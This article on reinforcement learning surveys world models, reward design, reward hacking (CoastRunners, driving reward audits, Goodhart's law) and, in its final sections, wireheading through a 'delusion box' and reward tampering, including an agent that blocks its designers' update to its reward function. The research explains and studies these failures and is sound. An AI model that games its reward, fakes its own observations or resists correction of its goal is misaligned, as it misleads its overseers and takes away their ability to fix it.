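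A world model should predict more than rewards. When Ma and colleagues removed the observation loss from DreamerV2, it did worse and its results varied widely between runs. Babaeizadeh and Erhan (2021), in *Evaluating Design Trade-offs in Visual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained world models that all saw the same images but had to predict different fractions of them. Agents generally did better as the fraction rose. Their performance also correlated more closely with the accuracy of the model's image predictions than with the accuracy of its reward predictions, and in some cases more accurate reward predictions went with a lower score. Rewards are probably too sparse to teach a network to recognize objects, but they are needed to teach it which objects matter for the task.

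### Measuring the distance to a goal

A reward head learns one task, or one set of tasks, from examples of reward. Some researchers avoid rewards altogether and describe the goal with an image. DINO-WM (2024) starts from a vision network that other researchers had already trained on ordinary photographs. It turns the current camera image into a set of features z and the goal image into features z_g. A world model learns from recorded actions how the features change, and the planner looks for the actions that minimize

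C = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²,

the squared distance between the features it predicts for the final step and those of the goal. The tests were in simulation. On one of them, pushing a T-shaped block into a given position, DINO-WM succeeded in 90% of attempts.

Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC (2025) applied the approach to real robots. Its vision network trained on more than a million hours of internet video, and its world model on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms, without any rewards. The researchers tested it on arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. The planner scores a sequence of actions by the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted features and the features of the goal image. The arm reached a given position in every attempt, grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%, and picked up and placed a cup in 80% and a box in 65%. For picking and placing,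 people supplied intermediate goal images as well as the final one, which in effect divided the task into steps. Performance also depended on the camera's position.

In these systems, people only write a formula for distance and provide a photograph of the goal. What counts as close to the goal depends mostly on features that the vision network learned for other purposes. Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the DINO-WM paper, has proposed building future agents around a cost module that is partly fixed by design.

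A goal image can also specify the wrong outcome. If the corridor robot's goal image shows the dock and the lamp, a plan that ends beside the lamp may score well even after someone has moved the dock. Similarity in features doesn't always mean progress either, since a robot on the wrong side of a thin wall might see nearly the same view as the goal image and still have a long way to drive. A single image also can't express a preference for sweeping the floor first.

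Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, tried to make the distance correspond to progress by breaking situations into parts. Their system, StateFactory, works on text. A language model turns each description of a situation into a list of objects with attributes, and does the same for the goal. For every object k in the goal, the program finds the best match i in the current situation, and then averages over the goal's objects:

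r̂ = average over k of max over i of [sim(name_k, name_i) × average similarity of their attributes]

If the goal is a hot mug in the cabinet and the cabinet contains a cold mug, the name and location match but the temperature doesn't. With similarities of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the reward is 0.5. In practice, a separate network computes the similarities by comparing pieces of text, and the reward depends heavily on whether that network can distinguish a statement from its contradiction.

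Shen and colleagues tested reward predictions in five text environments, including household chores, science experiments and online shopping. They measured error by D = √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true rewards. A perfect prediction scores 0, and one with no correlation scores 0.707. The "true" reward was a convention that people had chosen. It rises in equal steps along an expert's solution and stays at 0 for random behaviour.

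| Method | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Reward model trained on all five environments | 0.282 |
| StateFactory, with no training on them | 0.297 |
| Language model asked to rate progress directly | 0.322 |
| Naive baseline that predicts steadily rising reward | 0.540 |

Reward models trained on a single environment did well there and badly elsewhere. Shen and colleagues report that error rose by an average of 138% in unfamiliar environments. A model trained on household tasks, for instance, had an error of 0.212 on those tasks and 0.618 on shopping. The trained model beat the naive baseline in only four of the 20 pairings of a training environment with a different test environment.

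StateFactory's lead over a language model that rates progress directly was much smaller, and the language model did better in two of the five environments. Still, when the researchers used the predicted rewards to rank a language model's proposed actions, the language model's success rate rose from 34% to 56% on household tasks and from 23% to 35% on science experiments. They combined the rewards with a learned world model and a tree search only in a case study.

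### Where the hand-coding stops

People usually write the rule that sets the reward for an agent with a world model, but that rule often doesn't score the agent's imagined steps.

| System | What people write | What scores an imagined step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PILCO | A formula for the distance to a target | The formula |
| PETS | A reward formula | The formula |
| MuZero | The game's rewards, or the rule for who won | Learned reward and value |
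| DreamerV3 in Minecraft | A list of twelve milestones | Learned reward and value |
| Dreamer 4 | Rewards attached to recorded play | Learned reward and value |
| DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC | A formula for distance, with a goal image | The formula, applied to learned features |
| StateFactory | A rule for matching objects, with a goal in words | The rule, applied to a language model's descriptions |

Every system in the table except StateFactory, which only supplies the score, also learns its world model or uses one that another system learned. MuZero and the Dreamer agents have a hand-coded reward function but act on a learned approximation of it. This approximation is accurate where the agent has plenty of data and unreliable elsewhere, and a planner is likely to end up where it is unreliable.

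### Why planning picks out errors

Suppose the corridor robot is two steps from the dock. Driving straight in is worth 0.9, and the robot has done it so often that its models predict the value exactly. There are also 100 unfamiliar routes, each worth 0. The models' estimates for these routes are right on average, but each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5.

Any one unfamiliar route has a 3.6% chance of looking better than 0.9, but the planner compares all of them and picks the one with the highest estimate. The chance that at least one looks better than the direct route is 31% with ten unfamiliar routes and 97% with 100. So with 100 routes, the robot will usually set off on a worthless one whose estimate is higher than that of the best real route. Searching more routes makes this worse, because the highest estimate rises from an average of 1.25 among 100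 unfamiliar routes to 1.62 among 1,000.

No estimate in this example is biased. The overestimate comes entirely from choosing the maximum, because a route with a large error in its favour is more likely to win. The argument applies equally to errors in the reward model and errors in the world model. A planner with a perfect hand-coded reward will still choose badly if the world model wrongly predicts that some route leads to the dock. (Models of human preferences are open to the same effect.)

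In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a version of the video game Doom, entirely inside a learned model of the game. The agent's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, so the reward was trivial to code. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from launching fireballs, or extinguished fireballs as they formed, but these didn't work in the real game.

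The researchers could adjust how random the model's predictions were. With almost no randomness, the imagined monsters didn't fire, no matter what the agent did. The agent survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, where random behaviour lasted 210. With much more randomness, the agent could no longer rely on a particular flaw in the model, so it had to learn to dodge. It then survived for an average of 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game.

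Model errors can also spoil learning when the policy does not exploit them. When Deisenroth and colleagues ran PILCO on the pendulum task with the model's uncertainty switched off, so that it treated its best guess as certain, the success rate fell from 94.52% to 0%. According to the paper, the model had seen no states near the target early in training, so its long-range predictions were essentially arbitrary and never came close to the target. Small changes to the policy therefore made no difference to the predicted cost.

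### Keeping the planner honest

PETS trains five networks, each on a different random resampling of the data, and averages their predicted rewards. An unfamiliar route then wins only if the networks make similar errors about it. In the corridor, averaging five independent estimates would cut the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.22, and the chance that any of the 100 worthless routes wins would fall from 97% to about 0.3%. But networks trained on the same recordings tend to make the same mistakes. If half the variance of each network's error were shared by all five, the chance would still be 64%.

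Chua and colleagues found that ensembles of networks that predict a spread of outcomes did best on all their tasks except the simplest, pole balancing. Single networks that predicted one outcome did worst. The difference mattered more when the planner looked further ahead, because small errors compound from step to step. With a spread of predictions, the imagined copies of the state differ more the further they go into the future, so the distant future has less influence on the choice of action.

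The uncertainty estimates can be wrong in unfamiliar states. Chua and colleagues noticed that a network's predicted variance sometimes collapsed to zero or grew without limit away from the training data, because training had not constrained it there. They fixed this by keeping the variance within the range seen on the training data.

A stricter remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward, as a method called MOPO did in 2020 for agents that learn from fixed recordings:

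r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u measures how uncertain the model is, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the corridor planner is given the standard deviation of its estimates for unfamiliar routes, which is 0.5. Subtracting one standard deviation from those estimates lowers the chance of choosing a worthless route from 97% to 23%, and subtracting two lowers it to under 1%. The planner would also reject most unfamiliar routes that were really better than the direct one.

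Other systems restrict the plans directly. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner considers only movements of up to about 13 centimetres per step, because larger ones are rare in its training data. Dreamer 4 penalizes its policy for moving away from the policy that imitates human players. This keeps the imagined runs close to situations in the recordings, but it also limits how far the agent can depart from what people did in them.

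Caution matters less when the agent can collect new data, because trying a plan based on an error produces the data that corrects the error. PILCO's cost formula even favours uncertain states when the agent is far from the target. In one dimension, with σ at 0.25 metres, a state predicted with certainty to be a metre from the target has a cost of 0.9997. If the prediction has a standard deviation of half a metre, the expected cost falls to 0.91, because the state might turn out to be near the target. At the target, the same uncertainty raises the expected cost from 0 to 0.55, so the formula favours certainty there.

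Babaeizadeh and Erhan found that world models that fitted the data better usually gave better results when every agent learned from the same recordings. Those models did not always perform best when the agents had to gather their own data. The researchers attribute this to exploration, because an agent may learn more from trying actions that look risky or less rewarding.

New data can correct a learned reward only by bringing it closer to the reward signal. If the milestone list for Minecraft had contained a mistake, a more accurate reward head would have reproduced the mistake more accurately.

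## When the coded reward and the intended goal differ

Better learning can't correct a mistake in the reward. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 on CoastRunners, a motorboat racing video game. Human players try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around it. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming that a boat with a high score would also finish races.

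The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the course. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players. The corridor robot with a bonus for every step toward the dock had the same incentive to keep collecting reward instead of finishing.

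### What counts as reward hacking

The boat was reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designers did not want. To make this exact, researchers write the intended goal as a second reward function, the true reward, and call the coded reward a proxy for it. They also need a standard for how badly an agent must do by the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, take the standard from a base policy, such as typical human driving. A policy π optimized for the proxy is reward hacking if

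J(π, R) < J(π_base, R),

where J is the expected return and R is the true reward. They apply this only to proxies that are correlated with the true reward under the base policy, so a reward that never made sense doesn't count.

An agent that has simply learned badly gets a low coded reward too, and more training on the same reward may help it, whereas the boat would only have become better at circling.

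Reward hacking can happen without a bug, which is a difference between what programmers wrote and what they meant to write. The CoastRunners score, for example, worked as its programmers intended. Some bugs also do harm without reward hacking, for instance by crashing the training program. The two overlap when an agent exploits a bug to collect reward. In one experiment with the Atari game Riverraid, researchers rewarded agents for keeping their planes alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a simulator fault that stopped the plane at the start of the level while time went on, so they collected the reward without flying anywhere.

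Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest a test in which the designer takes a run that contains the unwanted behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and computes the coded return of both versions. If the original run has the higher return, the reward probably contains a loophole. They also object to the term "reward hacking", because it implies the agent is at fault for correctly optimizing a flawed formula.

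### An audit of rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues applied tests like this to published research on reinforcement learning for driving. They reviewed 19 papers and examined ten in detail, often writing to the researchers for missing information. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return of three simple trips, in which the car arrives safely, drives well until it crashes halfway, or stays parked.

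Nearly anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it out to a certain crash. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return. (One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.) These are four of the nine:

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 km drive in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
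| 1 km drive in CARLA, with larger penalties | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout in CARLA | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The reward in the first row comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It subtracts up to 2 points for being on the sidewalk and up to 2 for being in the wrong lane. A collision that does the maximum damage subtracts 0.00002 points, which the car regains by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. A crash also ends the trip, so the car misses the points for the remaining 500 metres but keeps those for the first 500.

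The intersection reward ranks the three trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how many crashes it would tolerate. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, with the rest ending in a crash. Driving and staying parked have equal returns when

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p),

which gives p ≈ 0.835, or about five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car could crash once every 110 metres and still score as well as if it had never moved. The strictest of the nine rewards breaks even at one crash per 1.02 km. By the researchers' rough estimate, that is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

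Drunk teenagers drive an estimated 2,000 km per crash. At 1 point per metre, a car earns two million points over that distance. The crash penalty would therefore have to be about two million points for any driver that crashes more often than a drunk teenager to score below a parked car.

Designers have a reason to avoid such penalties, since an agent that crashes often early in training may learn that not moving is safest. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its proper level as the driving improves. In that case the low penalty is temporary shaping, and the final reward still describes the task.

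The calculations rest on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, and they ignore discounting. They also describe the reward functions, not the behaviour of agents trained on them. Every function in the table still ranks arrival highest, so an agent that can drive safely has no reason to crash. The small penalty for a crash matters when safe driving is difficult, for example in heavy snow, when a sensible driver would stay at home. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in how the trained agents behaved, perhaps because the designers had adjusted their rewards until any such behaviour disappeared.

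The audit covers papers published up to about 2020. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the context of Autonomous Driving* (2024) still found that researchers gave too little attention to reward design. It adds that the right reward depends on the region, the weather and the type of road.

### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for proxies that no amount of optimization could turn against the true reward. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

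J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

An agent that switched from π′ to π would gain proxy reward and lose true reward. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable, which means that raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the proxy rewards only a clean attic, then cleaning just the attic instead of the other two rooms raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1, so the rewards are hackable. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Leaving out the kitchen can then make two choices of rooms tie under one reward and not the other, but it can't reverse their order.

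This safety disappears when the robot can act at random. One robot might clean only the kitchen every day, while another cleans only the attic on a random 90% of days. The kitchen robot has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0, and the attic robot has 0.9 on both. Optimizing the proxy can therefore lead from the better policy to the worse one.

The main theorem says that this always happens. If the set includes every policy that chooses its actions with some probability, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum:

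J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × (how often π takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted).

The reward supplies the weights. If two rewards rank any policies differently, some small trade-off raises one weighted sum and lowers the other, and adjusting the probabilities in a policy that allows it can produce that trade-off. In the house, this means spending slightly less time on the attic and slightly more on the kitchen.

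Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't help, because small trades are possible among those too. Considering only nearly deterministic policies doesn't help either. But Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies.

The theorem concerns whether a harmful change exists, and training may never find it. The definition also counts harmless cases. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, though nobody expects the robot to come across that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

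### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimizing a proxy lowers the true reward. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The researchers generated thousands of small environments, including grids, trees and worlds with random transitions. In each one they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two to make proxies at various distances from it. Then they optimized each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell. Because the rewards were random, this figure can't be applied to rewards that people design.

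They explain this geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates give how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in the same space. Optimizing a proxy reward means moving as far as possible in its direction without leaving the solid.

Suppose a robot has three hours a day to clean a hall and a kitchen. The proxy reward gives 2 points per hour for the hall and 1 for the kitchen, while the true reward gives 1 for the hall and 2 for the kitchen. The robot initially cleans neither.

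| Stage of training | Hours in hall | Hours in kitchen | Proxy reward | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three hours in use | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Proxy fully optimized | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

At first the robot can raise the proxy reward fastest by adding two hours in the hall for every hour in the kitchen. The intended reward rises too, because the robot is spending more time in both rooms. Once it has used up its three hours, it can raise the proxy further only by taking time away from the kitchen. The proxy was wrong from the start, but the error did no visible harm while the robot had idle time.

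Karwowski and colleagues measure the distance between two rewards by the angle between their directions, after discarding differences that can't affect how policies are ranked. An angle of 0 means the rewards rank all policies identically. In the cleaning example, the angle is about 37 degrees.

### Stronger agents, worse results

A more capable agent can optimize the proxy further. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the consequences in four simulated environments. They wrote nine flawed proxies, trained agents of different sizes on each, and scored them by a true reward they never received. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

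| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did larger agents do worse by the true reward? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic policy | Gives health too little weight | No |
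| Epidemic policy | Ignores political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival without shooting instead of points | No |
| Insulin dosing | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes, gradually |

In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a busy highway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. Stopping can increase the reward by raising the average speed. For example, if 20 cars on the highway and one merging car would all travel at 24 metres per second, but the merging car stops and the others speed up to 27, the average rises from 24 to 25.7. The passenger in the stopped car never gets to work, but that car has little effect on the average because it is only one of 21.

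Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable by means other than larger networks. When they let the traffic agent control its acceleration more precisely, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

Pan and colleagues ran each policy 30 times and found that the proxy and true rewards were usually positively correlated, even for agents that were reward hacking. The only negative correlation was for the proxy that used average speed in merging traffic. Checking for correlation would therefore have missed most of the problem, because a correlation measured on one policy's runs doesn't show how the two rewards would relate under a different policy.

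The count of five failures in nine depends on the researchers' choice of true reward. In the insulin task, larger agents lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, pricing insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. A patient who cared most about safety would call it a success. The traffic result, in which a car never leaves the ramp, is harder to dispute because hardly anyone would want that outcome.

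### Paying for a means as if it were the end

Hitting targets in CoastRunners was supposed to be a means to finishing the race, but the score rewarded it as an end in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small mistake of this kind can ruin the result.

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state. If it tries to leave, it reaches the means state with a small probability ε at each step. From there it can stay or move on to the end state, and after one step in the end state it returns to the common state. The true reward per step is 0 in the common state, −1 in the means state and a large number M in the end state.

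Take ε = 0.01 and M = 100. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. It earns 99 points every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the designers want to encourage progress and code a reward of 5 for the means, a twentieth of the reward for the end.

| State | True reward | Value, relative to the common state | Coded reward |
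| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 97.1 | 5 |
| End | 100 | 99.0 | 100 |

Under the coded reward, an agent that always moves on earns 105 points every 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while one that stays at the means forever earns 5 per step. Staying is therefore the best policy for the coded reward, but it earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average possible in this environment.

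The designers' mistake was to confuse reward with value. The means has a high value because it leads to the end, and a designer who senses this may write some of that value into the reward. Marklund and colleagues describe such a proxy, apart from its scale and zero point, as a blend:

(1 − β) × reward + β × value.

They prove that for any β above 0, the best policy for the proxy gets the worst possible true reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a β of just over 2% is enough.

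The harm depends on the long wait in the common state. If the agent could get back to the means in fewer than 19 steps on average, a coded reward of M/20 would do no harm, because repeating the cycle would yield more reward than staying. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever an agent can rarely revisit the states it should reach but can linger in states that merely lead to them. The boat race fits this pattern, since the boat could cross the finish line only once per race but the targets kept reappearing.

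Their proof covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general theorem to later work. They also show that a reward model can learn the same fault from human choices. Potential-based shaping avoids the fault in hand-written rewards, because staying at the means then earns nothing extra. But most designers don't shape rewards this way. Knox and colleagues found shaping in at least 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed, and none of the eight shaped rewards they examined closely was guaranteed to be safe.

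### Remedies and what they assume

The usual response to reward hacking is to change the reward and train again. In CoastRunners, the designers could pay for progress around the course. This often works, and it is how Sony AI arrived at the reward for its racing agent. It assumes that someone notices the failure, that the failure does little damage before then, and that the agents used for testing behave like the final one. Knox and colleagues doubt the last assumption, because they suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the ones they used to adjust the reward. In the merging task, a team that tested its reward on small networks would have seen nothing wrong. (Some researchers argue that revision will stop working altogether for much more capable agents.)

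Knox and colleagues accept revision in two cases. Designers may adjust shaping terms that they keep separate from the true reward, and they may change the reward itself if watching the agent has changed their minds about what they want. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes revision more systematic and guarantees, under its assumptions, that the best policy for the repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as a reference policy. This rules out hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, but the guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor.

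Another option is to leave the reward alone and limit how hard the agent optimizes it. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the optimization or the set of possible policies. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall in true reward. The rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If training moves the policy at an angle α to the proxy, the direction of movement is at most α + θ away from the true reward, so the true reward must be rising as long as α + θ is below 90 degrees.

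In the cleaning example, θ is 37 degrees. At first the robot moves straight in the proxy's direction, so α is 0 and training can continue. When the robot starts taking time from the kitchen, α jumps to 72 degrees and θ + α reaches 109, so training should stop. Stopping there keeps the true reward at 4 instead of letting it drop to 3, but the robot could have earned 6 by spending all three hours in the kitchen. Early stopping limits the damage from a wrong reward but doesn't correct the reward. It also requires knowing θ, and designers who could measure that angle would already know a good deal about the true reward. If they guess too low, the agent may train past the peak, and if they guess too high, it stops while the true reward is still rising.

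Designers can also keep the agent close to a policy they trust, as Dreamer 4 does by imitating human players, or raise an alarm when the agent strays from that policy. Pan and colleagues tested alarms that compared each agent's actions with those of a trusted policy. They measured how often each alarm ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing would score 50%. Every alarm scored below 60% on at least one task. A policy that differs from the trusted one may also be better, and the size of the difference doesn't show whether it is.

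Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli and colleagues suggested in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that the agent should treat the coded reward as evidence about the intended goal. Designers write a reward with certain training environments in mind, and they probably choose one that produces good behaviour there. The agent can therefore reason backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(true reward | coded reward) ∝ P(coded reward | true reward) × P(true reward).

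The method assumes that designers are more likely to write a coded reward if an agent trained on it would score higher on the true reward in the training environment. Suppose a cleaning robot's designers tested it in a bungalow and wrote a reward that doesn't mention stairs. Because the bungalow had no stairs, they would have been just as likely to write this reward whether the true reward heavily penalized falling down stairs or ignored it. The robot should therefore remain unsure about stairs, and a cautious planner will avoid them. The robot can be more confident about carpets if the bungalow had them and it drove over them in every test, because designers who objected would probably have written another reward.

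Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds where lava appeared only after training, and cautious planning kept the agent off it. The same caution would keep a robot away from a harmless new rug. The method also assumes that the agent knows which environments the designers had in mind and that the designers chose a sensible reward for them. The driving audit gives some reason to doubt the second assumption. As Knox and colleagues point out, methods of this kind have traditionally also assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of features people listed in advance, and that only the weights are unknown. The robot can be unsure about stairs only if one of those features distinguishes stairs from floor.

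## Can a utility function be written over a world model that is still learning?

People can list in advance the features that matter for cleaning a house, such as stairs and carpets. This is harder for an agent that learns its own concepts, because the designers would have to state the goal before the concepts exist. An argument that AI safety researchers have debated since 2022 concludes that nobody will manage this for complex goals, and that capable planning agents will have to learn their utility functions as well as their world models. It goes as follows:

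1. A planner chooses by comparing the futures that its world model predicts, so it needs a function that can score any future the model can produce.
2. That function needs an input. The agent has no direct access to the world, so the input must be either its observations or its internal state, which is its running estimate of what the world is like.
3. For a complex goal, people can't write an adequate function of the observations.
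4. They can't write an adequate function of the internal state either, because the agent is still learning how to represent the world.
5. A capable agent with a complex goal will therefore need a utility function fitted to data, such as examples of situations with scores attached.

The usual example is an agent that should maximize the number of paperclips in the far future. This goal is easy to state, and the function outputs a single number, but its input is hard to define.

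Suppose the function counts the paperclips in the agent's camera image. Its designers would have to know what a universe full of paperclips looks like through a camera, which nobody does. The function also doesn't count paperclips out of view. An agent looking at a shelf of 50 paperclips scores 50, but if it turns to the machine that makes them, its score drops to 0, so it does best to keep looking at the shelf. And if engineers swap the camera for a different kind of sensor, the function no longer fits its input.

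The internal state can include an estimate that 50 paperclips are still on the shelf. But designers would have to write a function that finds this estimate in an encoding that training has not yet produced. Even if they succeeded, further learning might change the encoding, and the function would then read something else.

The argument relies on how hard it seems to write such functions, so it doesn't prove that writing one is impossible. It covers only complex goals in complex environments. The dispute is over the third and fourth steps, and research on both began before 2022.

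### An agent that controls its own observations

Paperclips that are out of view are fairly easy to account for. A utility function can apply to the agent's whole history, so it could still count the paperclips on the shelf after the camera turned away. A harder problem is that the agent can act on its own sensors.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), represented an agent's ability to alter its own observations with an imaginary device called the delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent and turns each observation oₑ from the world into the observation the agent receives, o = d(oₑ). The agent writes the function d as part of its action. In practice, a delusion box could be reprogrammed hardware or a picture taped over a camera lens.

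Ring and Orseau asked which idealized agents would use the box. The first was a reinforcement learning agent whose reward is part of its observation and never exceeds 1. Let P be the probability it assigns to the existence of a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if there is a box but it doesn't use it. Using the box to show a constant reward of 1 is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

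P > 1/(2 − r̄).

If the reward for honest work is 0.5 per step, the threshold is 67%, and if it is 0.9, the threshold is 91%. An agent that explores enough can become almost certain that the box exists, so a higher reward for honest work only delays the switch.

An agent with a goal instead of a reward does no better if its observations define the goal. Ring and Orseau considered an agent that gets a utility of 1 once, when its observations show success, and this value halves with each step of delay. If real success takes ten steps and faking the observations with the box takes three, the box is worth using once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, which is less than 1%. An agent that gets utility for correct predictions would also use the box, because it could feed itself an easily predicted sequence.

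The exception is an agent whose utility comes from gaining knowledge. It avoids constant use of the box because it learns nothing from observations it programs itself. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not full proofs.

"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" considers environments that can overwrite the agent's code. A reinforcement learning agent with a delusion box, which lets it alter its own inputs, can always give itself full reward, so it loses reward only if something changes its code. In the special case the paper analyses, the agent's best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only task is to survive.

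### Judging futures by the current reward function

In the paperclip example, people write the reward function, but a computer in the agent's environment runs it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish tampering with that program from tampering with the information it receives. The boat in CoastRunners exploited the game's scoring rule without tampering with the rule or its inputs.

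Let R(S_t; Θ) be the reward that version Θ of the reward function gives to the state of the world at time t. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximizes the reward signal it will receive, which comes from whatever version is running at the time:

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t).

The alternative is to judge every future state by the version running now, at time k:

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k).

Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF (reward function) optimization. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

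Suppose the paperclip agent's reward function gives 1 for each paperclip, and the agent can make five a day for ten days. At the end of the second day, its designers plan to install a new reward function that gives 1 for each staple instead. The agent can make five staples a day too. It has three options:

- It can work and accept the update. It will make ten paperclips, then 40 staples.
- It can block the update. This takes the first day, after which it will make 45 paperclips.
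- It can rewrite the reward function to give 100 a day whatever happens, and lock out further changes. This also takes the first day, and afterwards the agent has no reason to work.

| Option | Future reward signal | Current function, allowing for changes in later behaviour | Current function, ignoring those changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work and accept the update | **50** | 10 | **50** |
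| Block the update | 45 | **45** | 45 |
| Rewrite the reward function | **900** | 0 | 45 |

An agent that maximizes its future reward signal rewrites the function. An agent that judges futures by its current function has no reason to do so, because 900 points from a different program don't count as paperclips. Its choice between the other two options depends on how it plans. If it takes into account that the update would make it produce staples, it blocks the update. If it plans as though all its later actions will serve the current function, it expects 50 paperclips from working and 45 from either kind of interference, so it works and accepts the update. (It is wrong about the 50 paperclips, since it will switch to staples on the third day.)

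Everitt and colleagues give a similar example of a simulated agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks by mistake. Visiting a person on the grid corrects the mistake. The agent can also change its reward function by walking onto certain tiles. It would get the most future reward by changing the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collecting both. The agent that foresees its own change of behaviour avoids the person and collects rocks, while the agent that ignores the change collects diamonds.

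Judging outcomes by the current reward function removes an agent's incentive to inflate its reward signal, but it can create an incentive to protect a mistaken goal from correction. An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function avoids this problem, but it also leaves the function open to accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may ignore such changes naturally.

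These results depend partly on the assumption that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can read the function, the agent might gain by changing it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The results also don't cover tampering with the function's input. If the current function counts paperclips in the camera image, a future with a picture of paperclips taped over the lens still scores well.

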